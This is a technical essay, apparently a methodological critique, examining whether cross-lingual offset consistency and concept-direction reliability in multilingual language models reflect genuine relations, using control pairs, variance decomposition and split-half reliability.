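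Suppose that, after the language shift is removed, every language's word for "man" lies within a distance r of that concept's average position, or centroid, and the same holds for "woman". Each language's offset then differs from the centroid offset by a vector of length at most 2r, so the sine of the angle between the two offsets is at most 2r/D, where D is the distance between the centroids. If r is a quarter of D, every language's offset is within 30 degrees of the centroid offset, and the consistency score is at least about 0.87. The same argument applies to any pair of concepts, including unrelated ones such as "tree" and "red".

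Mathewson's November version can be used to estimate how much consistency results from alignment in practice. He split the total variance of the 13,635 word vectors (101 concepts in 135 languages) into parts due to the concept, the language shift and perturbations specific to one word in one language. The table gives each part as a percentage.

| Input | Concept | Language shift | Perturbation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
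| Word in the English sentence | 64.4 | 3.8 | 31.8 |
| Word alone | 44.7 | 25.7 | 29.6 |

The language shift cancels in an offset, so only the other two parts contribute. Averaged over all pairs of the 101 concepts, the squared length of an offset divides between them in the same ratio, 64.4 to 31.8, so about 67% of it is common to all languages. The cosine with the centroid offset is roughly the square root of this share, 0.82.

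So two concepts picked at random from the list should have an offset consistency of about 0.82, and Mathewson's 22 pairs averaged 0.84. The estimate is rough, because it takes the ratio of two averages and pairs differ in how far apart their concepts are. Still, the general alignment of the vocabulary would produce about the same average, which leaves very little for relations to explain. Some individual pairs may be more consistent than alignment predicts, if the vectors for "man" and "woman" in a given language tend to be displaced in the same direction, but the average can't show whether any are.

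The same calculation gives an idea of how much the English sentence contributes. For words on their own, the share is 44.7 out of 74.3, or 60%, which corresponds to a consistency of about 0.78. Most of the agreement between languages is present without any English context. The sentence probably changes the scores by a few hundredths, so the doubt about it is less serious than it first appears.

The highest-scoring pair, "fire" and "water", also fits this explanation, because both are nature words with concrete meanings. When Mathewson measured individual concepts, words for people and for nature were the best aligned across languages (0.77 and 0.72), and verbs and pronouns were much worse (0.54 and 0.45).

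### One pair compared with its own translations

In March, Mathewson took the scores as a sign that the model preserves relations between concepts across languages, and he cited the word2vec analogies of Mikolov and colleagues in support. The website calls that work the closest precedent. It says that invariance across unrelated language families would be strong evidence of a universal conceptual structure, whereas invariance only among related languages might come from shared etymology.

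Agreement between Yoruba and Korean rules out shared etymology, which could explain agreement between Spanish and Italian. But NLLB-200 was trained on translations with the same objective for all four languages, so agreement between unrelated languages shows that the training worked on them. The same agreement would be more surprising in separately trained models, like the English, Chinese and French ones in the study by Zada and colleagues.

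The comparison with word2vec is also flawed. The word2vec analogies were meant to measure whether a relation is regular across different word pairs, but each of Mathewson's scores involves only one pair. The man/woman score compares the pair in English with the same pair in Turkish, for example, but not with other male and female words. For the same reason, 0.84 can't be compared with the average cosine of 0.295 that Fournier and colleagues found for inflections in word2vec.

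The word list also could not have been used to test whether gender offsets are parallel within a language, because man/woman is the only pair in Swadesh's final 100 words that differs only by sex. His longer list adds husband/wife and father/mother, which NLLB-200 could encode just as easily. With three pairs per language, one could run this test in English, Turkish and Yoruba.

Translation does not require these offsets to be parallel, because the direction from "father" to "mother" can be unrelated to the direction from "man" to "woman" without causing any mistranslation. But if the offsets are parallel in English, the alignment that makes Mathewson's scores hard to interpret would become an advantage, since it would carry much of the pattern over to the other languages.

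## The same measurement with control pairs

A control pair is two words with no particular relation, such as "tree" and "red". If control pairs score as high as "man" and "woman", a high offset consistency is not evidence of a relation. Mathewson added this comparison in November 2026. Seven control pairs, including tree/red, stone/sleep and seed/night, averaged 0.86, higher than the 0.82 average for fifteen related pairs, including man/woman, big/small, eat/drink and fire/water.

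These are almost certainly the same 22 pairs as in March, since their number, average, range and highest-scoring pair all match. If so, the March average of 0.84 already included seven pairs with no relation, which raised it. *Probing Conceptual Universals in a 200-Language Neural Translator*, the companion website, calls all 22 "semantic offset pairs", and the average control pair scores well above its 0.8 threshold for a universal relationship.

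The scores follow centroid separation, the distance between the average positions of the two concepts, rather than how related the concepts are. Across the 22 pairs, the correlation between offset consistency and centroid separation is 0.84, so separation alone accounts for about 71% of the variation in the scores. The average score is also 0.84, but this is a coincidence.

### The additive model

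To explain this pattern, Mathewson splits each word's vector into four parts. For concept c in language ℓ,

e(c, ℓ) = m + μ(c) + s(ℓ) + ε(c, ℓ)

- m is the overall mean of all the vectors.
- μ(c) is the concept part, the difference between the average of the concept's 135 words and the overall mean.
- s(ℓ) is the language shift, the difference between the average of the language's 101 words and the overall mean.
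- ε(c, ℓ) is the perturbation, which is whatever remains.

Here is an invented example with one coordinate, two languages and three concepts.

| | man | woman | tree | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language A | 1 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Language B | 5 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| Average | 3 | 4.5 | 9 | 5.5 |

The overall mean is 5.5. The concept part of "man" is 3 − 5.5 = −2.5, and the shift of language A is 4 − 5.5 = −1.5. Adding both to the mean gives 1.5, but the actual value for "man" in language A is 1, so its perturbation is −0.5. The perturbation of "woman" in language A is 0.

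The offset from "man" to "woman" is 2 in language A and 1 in language B, and the centroid offset is 1.5. The language shifts cancel, but the two offsets still differ from the centroid offset by +0.5 and −0.5 because of the perturbations of "man".

Any table of numbers splits up this way, so the sum is always exact. Whether it is a useful description depends on how large the perturbations are. In NLLB-200 they make up about 30% of the variance, as the shares in the previous section showed. (The abstract gives larger shares for the language shift than those, 45.7% for bare words and 13.7% in the English sentence, probably calculated on a different basis. Offsets are unaffected either way.)

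Subtracting each language's average, or centring, gives a better test of the model. Mathewson compared the typical distance between words for different concepts with the typical distance between translations of the same concept. For bare words the ratio was 1.15, so a translation was barely closer than an unrelated word. Centring raised the ratio to 2.46. In the English sentence it rose from 2.25 to 2.69. Shuffling the concept labels gave a ratio of 0.99. The improvement for bare words was slightly larger between languages with different scripts, which rules out shared spelling as the cause.

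The language shifts also vary along fewer directions than the concept parts, about 13 compared with about 39 out of 1,024, as estimated by the participation ratio. A language shift is thus a real and fairly simple feature of this encoder, but the perturbations determine offset consistency.

### Why distant concepts score higher

Subtracting two words in the same language leaves

offset in ℓ = [μ(b) − μ(a)] + [ε(b, ℓ) − ε(a, ℓ)]

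The first bracket is the centroid offset, with length D. The second is the language's deviation, with a typical length σ. By the right-angled triangle from the previous section, the offset consistency S is approximately

S ≈ D / √(D² + σ²)

S therefore rises with D. Similarly, if a map marks two towns each a kilometre out of place, the bearing between them is badly wrong when they are two kilometres apart and almost right when they are fifty kilometres apart.

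The 15 related pairs had an average separation of 10.18 and an average score of 0.82. Solving for σ gives about 7.1, which the table uses to predict the score at other separations.

| Centroid separation D | Predicted consistency | Angle with the centroid offset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 0.65 | 50° |
| 10.18 | 0.82 | 35° |
| 15 | 0.90 | 25° |
| 20 | 0.94 | 20° |

The values in this table don't depend on how the two words are related. Separations between about 7 and 20, with the same σ, could produce the full range of the 22 scores, from 0.70 to 0.94.

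"Tree" and "red" differ in topic and part of speech, as do "stone" and "sleep". In a space organized by meaning, such words lie far apart, so the formula gives them a high score. "Man" and "woman" are similar in almost everything except sex, so their offset is short, and a perturbation of a given size changes its direction more. A close relation between two words therefore lowers their score.

Mathewson attributes the dependence on distance to the language shift cancelling, but this is only half of the explanation. The other half is that the perturbations do not cancel. If the shift cancelled and there were no perturbations, every pair would score exactly 1 at any distance.

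The formula also affects the choice of layer. The average similarity of translations peaks at 0.86 in the next-to-last layer of the encoder. It falls to 0.80 in the last layer, where Mathewson took his offsets, but the concepts also move further apart. Offset consistency could rise or fall between these two layers, depending on whether D or σ grows faster, without any change in how the model represents relations.

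### Scores adjusted for distance

If distance raises the scores of unrelated pairs, related pairs should be compared with unrelated pairs at the same distance. Mathewson did this in several ways. The simplest was to fit a straight line that predicts a pair's score from its distance, then take the residual, the actual score minus the prediction. The average residual was +0.012 for related pairs and −0.025 for the unrelated controls. Man/woman was among the pairs furthest above the line, along with big/small and fire/water.

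The residuals around a fitted line always add up to zero, so if one group is below the line, the other must be above it. The meaningful result is the gap between the groups, about 0.037.

He tested significance with the Mann-Whitney U statistic, which counts how often a value from one group exceeds a value from the other. With 15 related pairs and 7 controls, there are 105 such comparisons.

| Test | Comparisons won by related pairs | p-value |
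| --- | --- | --- |
| Residual from a straight line | 90 of 105 | 0.003 |
| Same, leaving each language out of its own centroid | 89 of 105 | 0.004 |
| Residual from the theoretical curve | 83 of 105 | 0.016 |
| Same, for bare words | 96 of 105 | 0.0006 |
| Raw score against 15 matched controls | 154 of 225 | 0.045 |
| Residual against 15 matched controls | 211 of 225 | 0.00004 |

Leaving a language out of its own centroid removes a circularity, since each language's offset is otherwise part of the average it is compared to. With 135 languages, this circularity inflates a score of 0.82 by less than 0.002 under the formula's assumptions, so the nearly identical result was to be expected. When Spanish is left out, related languages such as Portuguese, Italian and Catalan are still in the average, so leaving out a whole language family at a time would be a more demanding test.

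The theoretical curve matters because the true relation between distance and score flattens as the score approaches 1. A straight line fitted to this relation runs above it at large distances, so distant pairs fall below the line whether or not they are related. The seven controls probably tend to be the distant pairs. Replacing the line with the curve weakened the result in the sentence condition, from 90 wins to 83, but did not remove it. One weakness of the curve is that it assumes σ is the same for every pair.

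### Matched controls

The most informative comparison uses a new set of 15 control pairs. Mathewson matched them to the related pairs in part of speech and centroid separation, and included only pairs whose two concepts no language in a large database expresses with a single word. The average separation was 10.18 for the related pairs and 10.74 for the controls, a difference that is not statistically significant (p = 0.30). The average score was 0.82 for the related pairs and 0.78 for the controls.

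Matching control pairs for part of speech clearly improves on pairs like tree/red and stone/sleep, because NLLB-200 aligns verbs across languages much less well than nouns. Matching for distance reverses the original result, and related pairs now score 0.04 higher than control pairs.

The margin is small. The offsets of related pairs are on average about 35 degrees from the centroid offset, and those of the controls about 39 degrees. The cosine between two languages' offsets, which is roughly the square of the score, would be 0.67 for related pairs and 0.61 for controls. Two words with nothing in common except their distance and part of speech score 95% as high as a related pair.

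The control pairs were slightly further apart than the related pairs (10.74 versus 10.18), which raised their score, so the gap of 0.04 is a slight underestimate. The controls' separation and their score of 0.78 imply σ ≈ 8.6. With that σ and a separation of 10.18, they would have scored about 0.76, and the gap would be nearly 0.06.

The p-value of 0.045 for the raw scores is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the test is one-sided and a two-sided test would give about 0.09. The residuals separate the two groups much more clearly (211 of 225) because they remove the scatter caused by differences in distance within each group. I trust the direction of the effect because it is the same in every version of the test, but all six tests reuse the same 15 related pairs.

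Those 15 pairs are the main limitation. They were chosen by hand and include opposites (big/small), activities (eat/drink), a cause and its effect (kill/die) and pronouns (I/we). Mostly, the two words in each pair just share a topic. The list of 101 words contains 5,050 possible pairs, and Mathewson already uses all of them in another part of the paper. Scoring every pair would show where man/woman ranks among, say, the few hundred pairs with a separation closest to its own. The shuffled-pair baseline for the word2vec analogies likewise compared a relation with many arbitrary pairings of the same kind of words.

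### Correlated perturbations

If related pairs beat controls at the same distance, their σ must be smaller. The deviation is the difference between two perturbations, so its squared length is

σ² = |ε(a)|² + |ε(b)|² − 2 ε(a) · ε(b)

This can be smaller for two reasons. The perturbations can be shorter, meaning each word is closer to the position that its concept part and language shift predict. Or they can point in similar directions, so that they partly cancel when one word is subtracted from the other. If a language moves its words for "man" and "woman" by the same amount in the same direction, the offset between them does not change.

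Mathewson tested the second possibility directly by taking the cosine between the two words' perturbations in each language. The cosine averaged +0.17 for related pairs and 0.00 for the seven original controls. Man/woman had the highest value, +0.35, followed by I/we (+0.34), die/kill (+0.24) and eat/drink (+0.21). For bare words, the averages were +0.23 for related pairs and −0.01 for controls, so the effect does not come from the English sentence.

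One would expect values near zero for arbitrary pairs. The perturbations of a language's 101 words sum to zero by construction, so if they have similar lengths, the average cosine over all pairs is about −0.01.

By a rough calculation, about half of the related pairs' advantage comes from this correlation, meaning from perturbations that move together. The scores imply a σ of 7.1 for related pairs and 8.6 for matched controls, so σ² is about 32% lower for related pairs. If both perturbations in a pair are equally long, a correlation of 0.17 lowers σ² by 17%. The other half of the advantage would have to come from shorter perturbations, that is, from ordinary word alignment. The correlation matters more for man/woman, where at a separation of 10.18 a correlation of 0.35 would by itself raise the expected score from about 0.76 to 0.83.

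#### The p-value

In both conditions, all 15 related pairs had higher correlations than all 7 controls. The paper gives a p-value of 5.86 × 10⁻⁶ for this, or 1 in 170,544, because there are 170,544 ways to choose which 7 of the 22 pairs are controls and only one puts all the controls at the bottom. This p-value is the smallest possible with 15 related pairs and 7 controls, and it would be the same whether the weakest related pair exceeded the strongest control by 0.001 or by 0.3.

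The related pairs also came out ahead in all 225 comparisons with the matched controls. The paper reports p = 1.70 × 10⁻⁶ from a normal approximation; the exact value would be about 1 in 155 million. Both p-values measure how cleanly the labels separate a few dozen chosen pairs. They don't show that the pairs are representative of relations in general, or why the perturbations are correlated.

#### Possible causes

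Mathewson concludes that a language that displaces "man" displaces "woman" in the same way, and that this coupling identifies genuine relations. The measurement supports the first claim, but the coupling has at least three other explanations that don't involve a shared representation of the relation between the two words.

The two words in a pair may share a stem. Mandarin "nánrén" (man) and "nǚrén" (woman) both end in the word for "person", and "wǒmen" (we) is "wǒ" (I) with a plural ending. Turkish "öldürmek" (to kill) is built from "ölmek" (to die). Because a word's vector is the average over its pieces, a shared piece makes the two words' perturbations more alike. Some languages build three of the four most highly correlated pairs this way. Leaving out every language in which the two words share a piece would show how much of the correlation depends on shared pieces.

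Another possible cause is topic. Suppose most of the training text for one language comes from religious books. Its words for people may all be displaced in a common direction, towards the way people are described in those books. "Man" and "woman" would then have correlated perturbations, but so would "man" and "person", or "woman" and "I". Mathewson describes the perturbations as "domain-coupled", which fits this explanation better than one about specific relations. Telling the two explanations apart requires control pairs from the same topic with no special relation, such as two unconnected animals or two unconnected parts of the body.

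The third explanation is that a language's space may be stretched or shrunk, whereas the additive model only allows each language to move its words by a common shift. Suppose the words of one language all lie 10% closer to the centre than average, perhaps because the model has learned them less well. If "man" is at (4, 1) and "woman" at (4, −1) relative to the centre, their perturbations are (−0.4, −0.1) and (−0.4, 0.1), with a cosine of 0.88. For two concepts at right angles, such as (4, 0) and (0, 4), the cosine is 0. Scaling alone therefore reproduces a higher cosine for related pairs than for controls, while the man-to-woman offset shrinks from (0, −2) to (0, −1.8) and keeps its direction.

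The matched controls don't rule this out, because two pairs with the same separation can have very different angles measured from the centre. Two words 10 units apart lie in nearly the same direction from the centre if they are far from it, but may lie on opposite sides if they are close to it. One could match controls on this angle as well, or fit a separate scale for each language before computing the perturbations.

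### How many languages fit in one space

A translation model could eliminate its perturbations only if one space had room for a shared set of concepts plus a separate shift for each language. The August 2026 proof by Bafna and colleagues, whose result appears in the first section, shows step by step why this takes so little room.

They start with a set of unit-length concept vectors z, no two of which have a cosine above some limit γ. They require three things of the multilingual space.

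- Within every language, the similarities between concepts must have the same order as in the original concept space.
- Every word must be closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept in any language.
- No two words may coincide. Otherwise one could put all translations on a single point, which would satisfy the other two conditions trivially.

The construction gives each language a vector u in a separate block of dimensions and joins it to the concept vector. In the simplest case, where u also has length 1, the cosine between concept c in language ℓ and concept d in language m is

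[z(c) · z(d) + u(ℓ) · u(m)] / 2

Within one language the second term is always 1, so the cosine is (z(c) · z(d) + 1)/2. This maps the original similarity to a narrower range without changing the order of the similarities.

For two translations, the first term is 1, so their cosine is (1 + u(ℓ) · u(m))/2. For two different concepts, the cosine is at most (γ + 1)/2. The second condition therefore holds whenever u(ℓ) · u(m) is greater than γ, meaning that any two languages differ less than any two concepts do.

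The remaining question is how many language vectors fit if all must be fairly close together without coinciding. Bafna and colleagues used γ = 0.9 and a maximum cosine of 0.99, which puts the vectors between 8 and 26 degrees apart. The number of directions that fit within these limits grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so each doubling of the number of languages requires about the same number of extra dimensions.

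They also proved that no arrangement can do fundamentally better. The words for a single concept in L languages must all be at least a fixed angle apart, so caps of a fixed size can be drawn around them on the sphere without overlapping. The number of such caps that fit on a sphere is at most exponential in its dimension.

A random construction proves that 30 extra dimensions are enough for 7,000 languages. Every language vector has the same first coordinate, √0.945, and its other 29 coordinates are a random unit vector y scaled to length √0.055. The cosine between two language vectors is then 0.945 + 0.055 y · y′, where y and y′ are their random unit vectors. It stays between 0.9 and 0.99 as long as y · y′ is between −9/11 and 9/11. A random pair falls outside this range with a probability of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸. There are about 24.5 million pairs among 7,000 languages, so the expected number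 of violations is about 0.8. Since this is below 1, at least one draw must have no violations.

Every pair of words has an offset consistency of exactly 1 in this space, so related pairs have no advantage over controls. Any advantage they have in NLLB-200 must come from the model's perturbations from this ideal, and improving its alignment should shrink that advantage. The excess over controls is therefore an odd measure of how well a model represents relations.

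The proof assumes that all languages share one set of concepts with the same meanings. Bafna and colleagues acknowledge that real languages have concepts of their own and relate concepts differently, which would take additional dimensions. For example, a language with one word for both "man" and "person" does not fit the construction without a change like this.

### Perturbations and the amount of training data

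If a lack of room does not cause the perturbations, the amount of text is an obvious candidate. The 40 high-resource languages scored 0.89 and the other 95 scored 0.80, which is consistent with this, and the better-resourced language scored higher in about 82% of comparisons (p = 3.6 × 10⁻⁹). The average of the two figures, weighted by the number of languages, is 0.83, so they presumably cover only the 15 related pairs.

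By the formula, a score of 0.89 means that a language's deviation is about 0.51 times as long as the centroid offset, and a score of 0.80 means it is 0.75 times as long. The squared deviation is more than twice as large in the languages with less data. The 0.09 difference in score between the two groups is about twice the raw advantage of related pairs over matched controls.

Well-resourced languages also had better-aligned basic words and colour terms, by similarly significant margins. The gap in offset consistency seems to be part of this general difference in word alignment and to need no separate explanation based on relations. Resource level is confounded with language family, since many of the best-resourced languages are Indo-European, the family with the most weight in the centroid offset.

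A small experiment by Bafna and colleagues supports the idea that data plays a role. They trained four-layer BERT-style encoders on up to 100 languages. As they added languages, they measured how well each language's neighbourhoods of similar texts matched those of a strong English model, and how often a text's translation was its nearest neighbour in another language. They varied whether the total amount of text was fixed or grew with the number of languages, whether all languages got equal amounts, and whether they evaluated all languages or the same ten throughout.

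In four of the eight combinations, both measures got worse as the number of languages grew. In the other four, at least one measure was stable or improved, generally because the evaluated languages kept a large amount of text. For example, results for ten well-resourced languages stayed roughly steady when the team added other languages without reducing the text for those ten. The models were far smaller than NLLB-200 and trained on monolingual text, so this is only indirect evidence about translation encoders, but it is consistent with the resource gap.

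If the controls' squared deviation is larger than that of related pairs by the same proportion in every language, about 47% by the estimates above, related pairs should beat controls by about 0.04 in the 40 well-resourced languages and by about 0.06 in the other 95. If the advantage were instead larger in languages with more data, it would be harder to dismiss as a by-product of imperfect alignment. Testing this would only require scoring the matched controls separately for the two groups.

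## How reproducible a direction is within one language: English, Hausa and Yoruba

A concept direction is an estimate that depends on the words or texts used to compute it. A model returns the same vectors every time for the same text, but a different set of texts in the same language gives a somewhat different direction. The directions estimated for two languages can therefore differ because of the choice of texts alone.

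Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, computed a direction for each emotion in the speech model Moshi by subtracting the model's average internal state on neutral recordings from its average on recordings of that emotion. Two "angry" directions from separate groups of speakers had a cosine of 0.65, and an "angry" direction from one group and a "surprise" direction from the other had a cosine of 0.60. These values are so close that the method seems hardly able to tell the two emotions apart, though 0.60 alone could be read as a sign that they are loosely related.

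### The highest cosine to expect

Split-half agreement is the cosine between two estimates of a direction made from separate halves of the data. Suppose each half gives the true direction, with length T, plus an independent error of length s. By the formula used earlier for the offsets of two languages, with sampling error in place of the languages' deviations, the agreement r is approximately

r = T² / (T² + s²)

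Averaging the two halves cuts the squared error in half. An estimate from all the data therefore has a higher reliability g, the cosine one would expect between it and another estimate from equally many texts:

g = T² / (T² + s²/2) = 2r / (1 + r)

This is the Spearman–Brown correction, which dates from 1910. Psychologists use it to work out the reliability of a whole test from the agreement between its halves.

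Now take a direction from each of two languages, A and B. Independent errors make both estimates longer but add nothing, on average, to their dot product. If the true directions have a cosine of ρ, the expected cosine between the estimates is

ρ × √(g_A × g_B)

*A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the same formula for how measurement error weakens correlations between test scores, an effect called attenuation.

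For example, suppose the agreement between halves is 0.80 in one language and 0.30 in the other. The correction raises these to 0.89 and 0.46, and √(0.89 × 0.46) ≈ 0.64. Even if the two languages had exactly the same true direction, the expected cosine would be only about 0.64, an angle of 50 degrees. An observed cosine of 0.45 would then suggest a true cosine of about 0.70.

If each language's estimate used only half of its data, the ceiling on the expected cosine between the two languages would be √(0.80 × 0.30) ≈ 0.49. This is higher than the noisier language's agreement with itself, 0.30, because the other language's estimate is much less noisy. The ceiling lies between the two languages' own scores, and calculating it requires both.

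The formulas assume independent errors, which real texts may not have, but they can work well. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, estimated directions for 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty and deception, from stories written by language models. With 8 stories per side, two independent estimates had a median cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. For n times as much data, the Spearman–Brown formula becomes

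nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 16 times as many stories, it predicts 0.91 to 0.93, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues found with 128 stories per side.

Dividing an observed cosine by its ceiling to estimate the true cosine is riskier. In a simulation in *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations*, the true correlation was 0.80 and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to 1.72. When estimates are noisy, reporting the observed cosine next to its ceiling is safer.

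### Sentiment in three languages

In *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured split-half agreement for sentiment in English and in two West African languages from different families, Hausa and Yoruba. For each language they collected 100 pairs of short texts, four on each of 25 topics. Each pair has a pleased message and an annoyed message about the same thing. Native speakers wrote the Hausa and Yoruba texts without seeing the English ones.

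The team ran the texts through three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B and 12B) and through Jacaranda Health's AfroLlama. Models split text into pieces called tokens, and the team took the vector at the last token of each message. To get the sentiment direction, they subtracted the annoyed vector from the pleased vector in each pair and averaged the differences.

They chose the layer with the highest agreement on ten topics and scored it on the other fifteen, because scoring it on the same ten would have favored layers that happened to do well on them. To compute the score, they randomly split the fifteen topics into groups of seven and eight, took the cosine between the directions computed from the two groups, and averaged over 100 such splits. They kept all four pairs on a topic in the same group so that a shared topic could not raise the agreement.

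They also trained a classifier on the ten selection topics to tell pleased messages from annoyed ones. The table shows split-half agreement at the selected layer, with the classifier's accuracy on the other fifteen topics in brackets. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Model | English | Hausa | Yoruba |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.852 (98.3%) | 0.703 (76.7%) | 0.101 (62.5%) |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.870 (100%) | 0.762 (80.8%) | 0.399 (68.3%) |
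| Gemma 4 12B | 0.804 (99.2%) | 0.598 (80.8%) | 0.185 (62.5%) |
| AfroLlama | 0.737 (96.7%) | 0.589 (86.7%) | 0.329 (74.2%) |

In every model, agreement was highest in English, lower in Hausa and lowest in Yoruba. The order also held in all 77 complete comparisons when the team repeated the analysis with twenty different divisions of the topics. This shows that the order doesn't depend on which topics were used to choose the layer, but the comparisons aren't independent confirmations because they reuse the same 100 pairs per language. The individual values varied a good deal, with Yoruba agreement in E2B ranging from −0.117 to 0.275.

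Said and colleagues compared directions only within each language, but their scores limit how high a cosine to expect between languages. If all three languages had the same sentiment direction, the attenuation formula would predict a cosine of 0.79 to 0.90 between English and Hausa directions from 60 pairs each, depending on the model, and 0.41 to 0.73 between English and Yoruba. In E2B, a cosine of about 0.4 between English and Yoruba is therefore what we would expect if the two languages had the same direction.

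More text would raise these ceilings. Each half of the data had about 30 pairs. By the Spearman–Brown formula, two Yoruba estimates would need about 180 pairs per half to agree at 0.80 in E4B, and over a thousand in E2B. The E2B figure is very rough because the 95% interval for E2B's agreement, −0.10 to 0.30, includes zero.

### Classifiers succeed before directions settle

The classifiers beat chance in Yoruba even where the direction was barely reproducible. Scherbakov and colleagues found the same pattern in a cleaner setting. Directions built from 8 stories per side separated new stories well, with a median AUC of 0.81 to 0.93, although two such directions had a cosine below 0.5 with each other.

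A direction can separate two groups of texts if it has some component along the true difference, and many quite different directions do. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, similarly found that different kinds of training prompt gave vectors that pointed in distinct directions but changed a model's behaviour about equally well when added to its internal state. A classifier trained in one language can therefore work in another even if the two languages have different directions, as the gender experiments on mBERT also showed.

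The direction formed by the classifier's weights was less stable than the simple average of differences. With E2B and English, for example, split-half agreement was 0.516 for the weights and 0.858 for the average. The average was more stable in all 23 combinations of model, language and method that the team could compare, but they had chosen the layers to suit the average, which gave it an advantage.

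Yoruba accuracy was also well below English accuracy, so Yoruba was lower on both accuracy and reproducibility. The models probably represent Yoruba sentiment more weakly, which still lets them predict the label more often than not but isn't enough to estimate a reproducible direction from 30 pairs.

### Splitting words into pieces

A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary, and it tends to split words more finely in languages that were scarce in the text used to build that vocabulary. The average number of pieces per word, or fertility, was 1.14 in English, 1.78 to 2.03 in Hausa and 2.57 to 2.95 in Yoruba. Agreement fell as fertility rose, so the tokenizer may be a cause. When a word is split into several pieces, its meaning is spread over several vectors, and the last piece of a message may carry little of it.

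Said and colleagues say they are not claiming that fertility causes the differences. Their sample is only three languages, even though they tested four models, and the languages with more finely split words also differ from English in family, structure and amount of training text.

Two other results in the study indicate that the tokenizer is at best a partial explanation. The three Gemma models split the Yoruba texts equally finely, at 2.57 pieces per word, yet their agreement ranged from 0.101 to 0.399. AfroLlama splits Yoruba more finely than all three but had higher agreement than two of them. If the problem is that meaning is spread over pieces, averaging over all the tokens of a message should help. It raised Yoruba agreement in E2B and 12B but lowered it in E4B, and none of these changes was statistically clear. In English and Hausa, averaging lowered agreement in every model.

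The texts could also account for part of the gap. Three native speakers wrote the texts for each language, each covering different topics, so the study cannot separate differences between writers from differences between topics. If the Yoruba writers varied more in how they expressed annoyance, Yoruba agreement would be lower in any model. Sentiment is also only one contrast, and the gap might be smaller for a contrast that depends less on tone.

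### High agreement on sentence length

High agreement may mean that the direction has picked up something besides sentiment. If annoyed messages tend to be longer or shorter than pleased ones, the difference between them reflects sentence length as well as sentiment, and length may be the more stable of the two.

To check for this, Said and colleagues estimated a length direction by averaging the two vectors in each pair, then contrasting pairs that had more words than the median against those with fewer. They rejected any layer where the absolute cosine between the sentiment and length directions was 0.15 or more.

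The check changed the result most for AfroLlama in Yoruba, when the team averaged over all tokens. Without it, the procedure chose layer 2, where agreement on the selection topics was 0.943, far higher than any Yoruba score in the table. But the overlap with the length direction was 0.997, so the most reproducible "sentiment" direction was almost identical to the direction for sentence length. No layer passed the check. When the team relaxed the limit to 0.20, one layer passed, and its agreement on the other fifteen topics was 0.385.

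The limit is arbitrary, and moving it between 0.10 and 0.25 changed which layer was chosen, or whether any was, in 8 of 24 combinations. The check also covers only length, while Kuli's directions were confounded by the speakers' voices. When the directions for two emotions came from the same ten speakers, about a third of their apparent similarity was due to the shared voices.

A direction might also reflect only a few distinctive words. To test this, Scherbakov and colleagues took ten contrasts and replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns. Eight of the ten directions kept a cosine of 0.94 to 0.98 with the original, but one, for a contrast in utilitarian reasoning, fell to 0.78. Replacing random words hardly changed any of the directions.

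### Native and translated texts

Most comparisons between languages use translated material because it keeps the content the same. Said and colleagues tested whether translation affects the direction. In addition to native Hausa and Yoruba texts, they used three other versions in each language: human translations of the English pairs, machine translations of the English pairs, and native texts machine-translated into English and back. They used the 3.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200 for all machine translation. They computed a direction from each version and compared it with the native direction in the same language, model and layer.

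The median cosine with the native direction was 0.338 for human translations, 0.398 for machine translations and 0.756 for back-translated texts. These values are low for directions that are supposed to represent the same concept in the same language, but the highest achievable cosine is also low.

Noise seems to explain much of the shortfall for human translations. Their cosines were mostly below the ceiling, but the intervals for the gap were wide, and every interval the team could compute included zero. Noise explains less of the shortfall for machine translations. In Hausa, using the last token, the cosine between the native and machine-translated directions was 0.17 to 0.33 below the ceiling, and the interval for the gap excluded zero in all four models. Translation may not be the only cause of this gap, since the translated messages express the feelings of English writers and the native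 ones those of Hausa writers.

All 15 cosines for back-translated texts were above the ceiling, which is possible because the errors are not independent. The back-translated texts are versions of the native sentences, so any quirk in the choice of sentences shifts both directions similarly. Studies that translate one set of English sentences into many languages have the same problem, and the languages can appear to agree better than their noise allows.

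Translation also affected how reproducible a direction looked. In Yoruba, directions computed from machine-translated texts had higher split-half agreement than those from native texts in all four models, for example 0.453 against 0.185 in Gemma 4 12B. In Hausa, they had lower agreement in all four. An experimenter with only machine-translated Yoruba texts would conclude that the models' sentiment direction is much more reproducible than it is in native Yoruba writing.

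Translated test material behaves differently from original text. *Translation Artifacts in Cross-lingual Transfer Learning* (Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre, 2020) studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Translating the two sentences separately removes some of their shared words, which models rely on. Training a model on English that had been translated into Finnish and back raised its average accuracy on machine-translated tests from 77.7% to 82.3%, but did not help on the original English test. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) reviews such results and concludes that the effects are systematic biases rather than noise, so a larger sample of translated texts would not remove them.

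The source of the text can matter more than the language. Scherbakov and colleagues had two language models write their stories in five languages. The direction from one language's stories had a median cosine of about 0.95 with the direction from the other four languages. The directions from the two models' stories had a cosine of only about 0.87, although each model wrote 500 stories per side, enough for directions from random halves of the collection to reach 0.99. The high agreement between languages may be partly due to the same two models writing the stories in all five.

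Single words can also match simply because a translation tool left them in English. *Comparable Corpora* (2025) shows part of an English word list that Google Translate had put into Hausa. "Abacus" and "abalone" came out unchanged, so the offset between them would match for the same reason as an offset between loanwords.

### Consequences for offset vectors

The man-to-woman offset in one language comes from one word pair, so there is no set of pairs to split in half to test whether the offset is reproducible. One could instead put the two words into, say, twenty sentences, compute the offset from ten of them and again from the other ten, and take the cosine between the two offsets.

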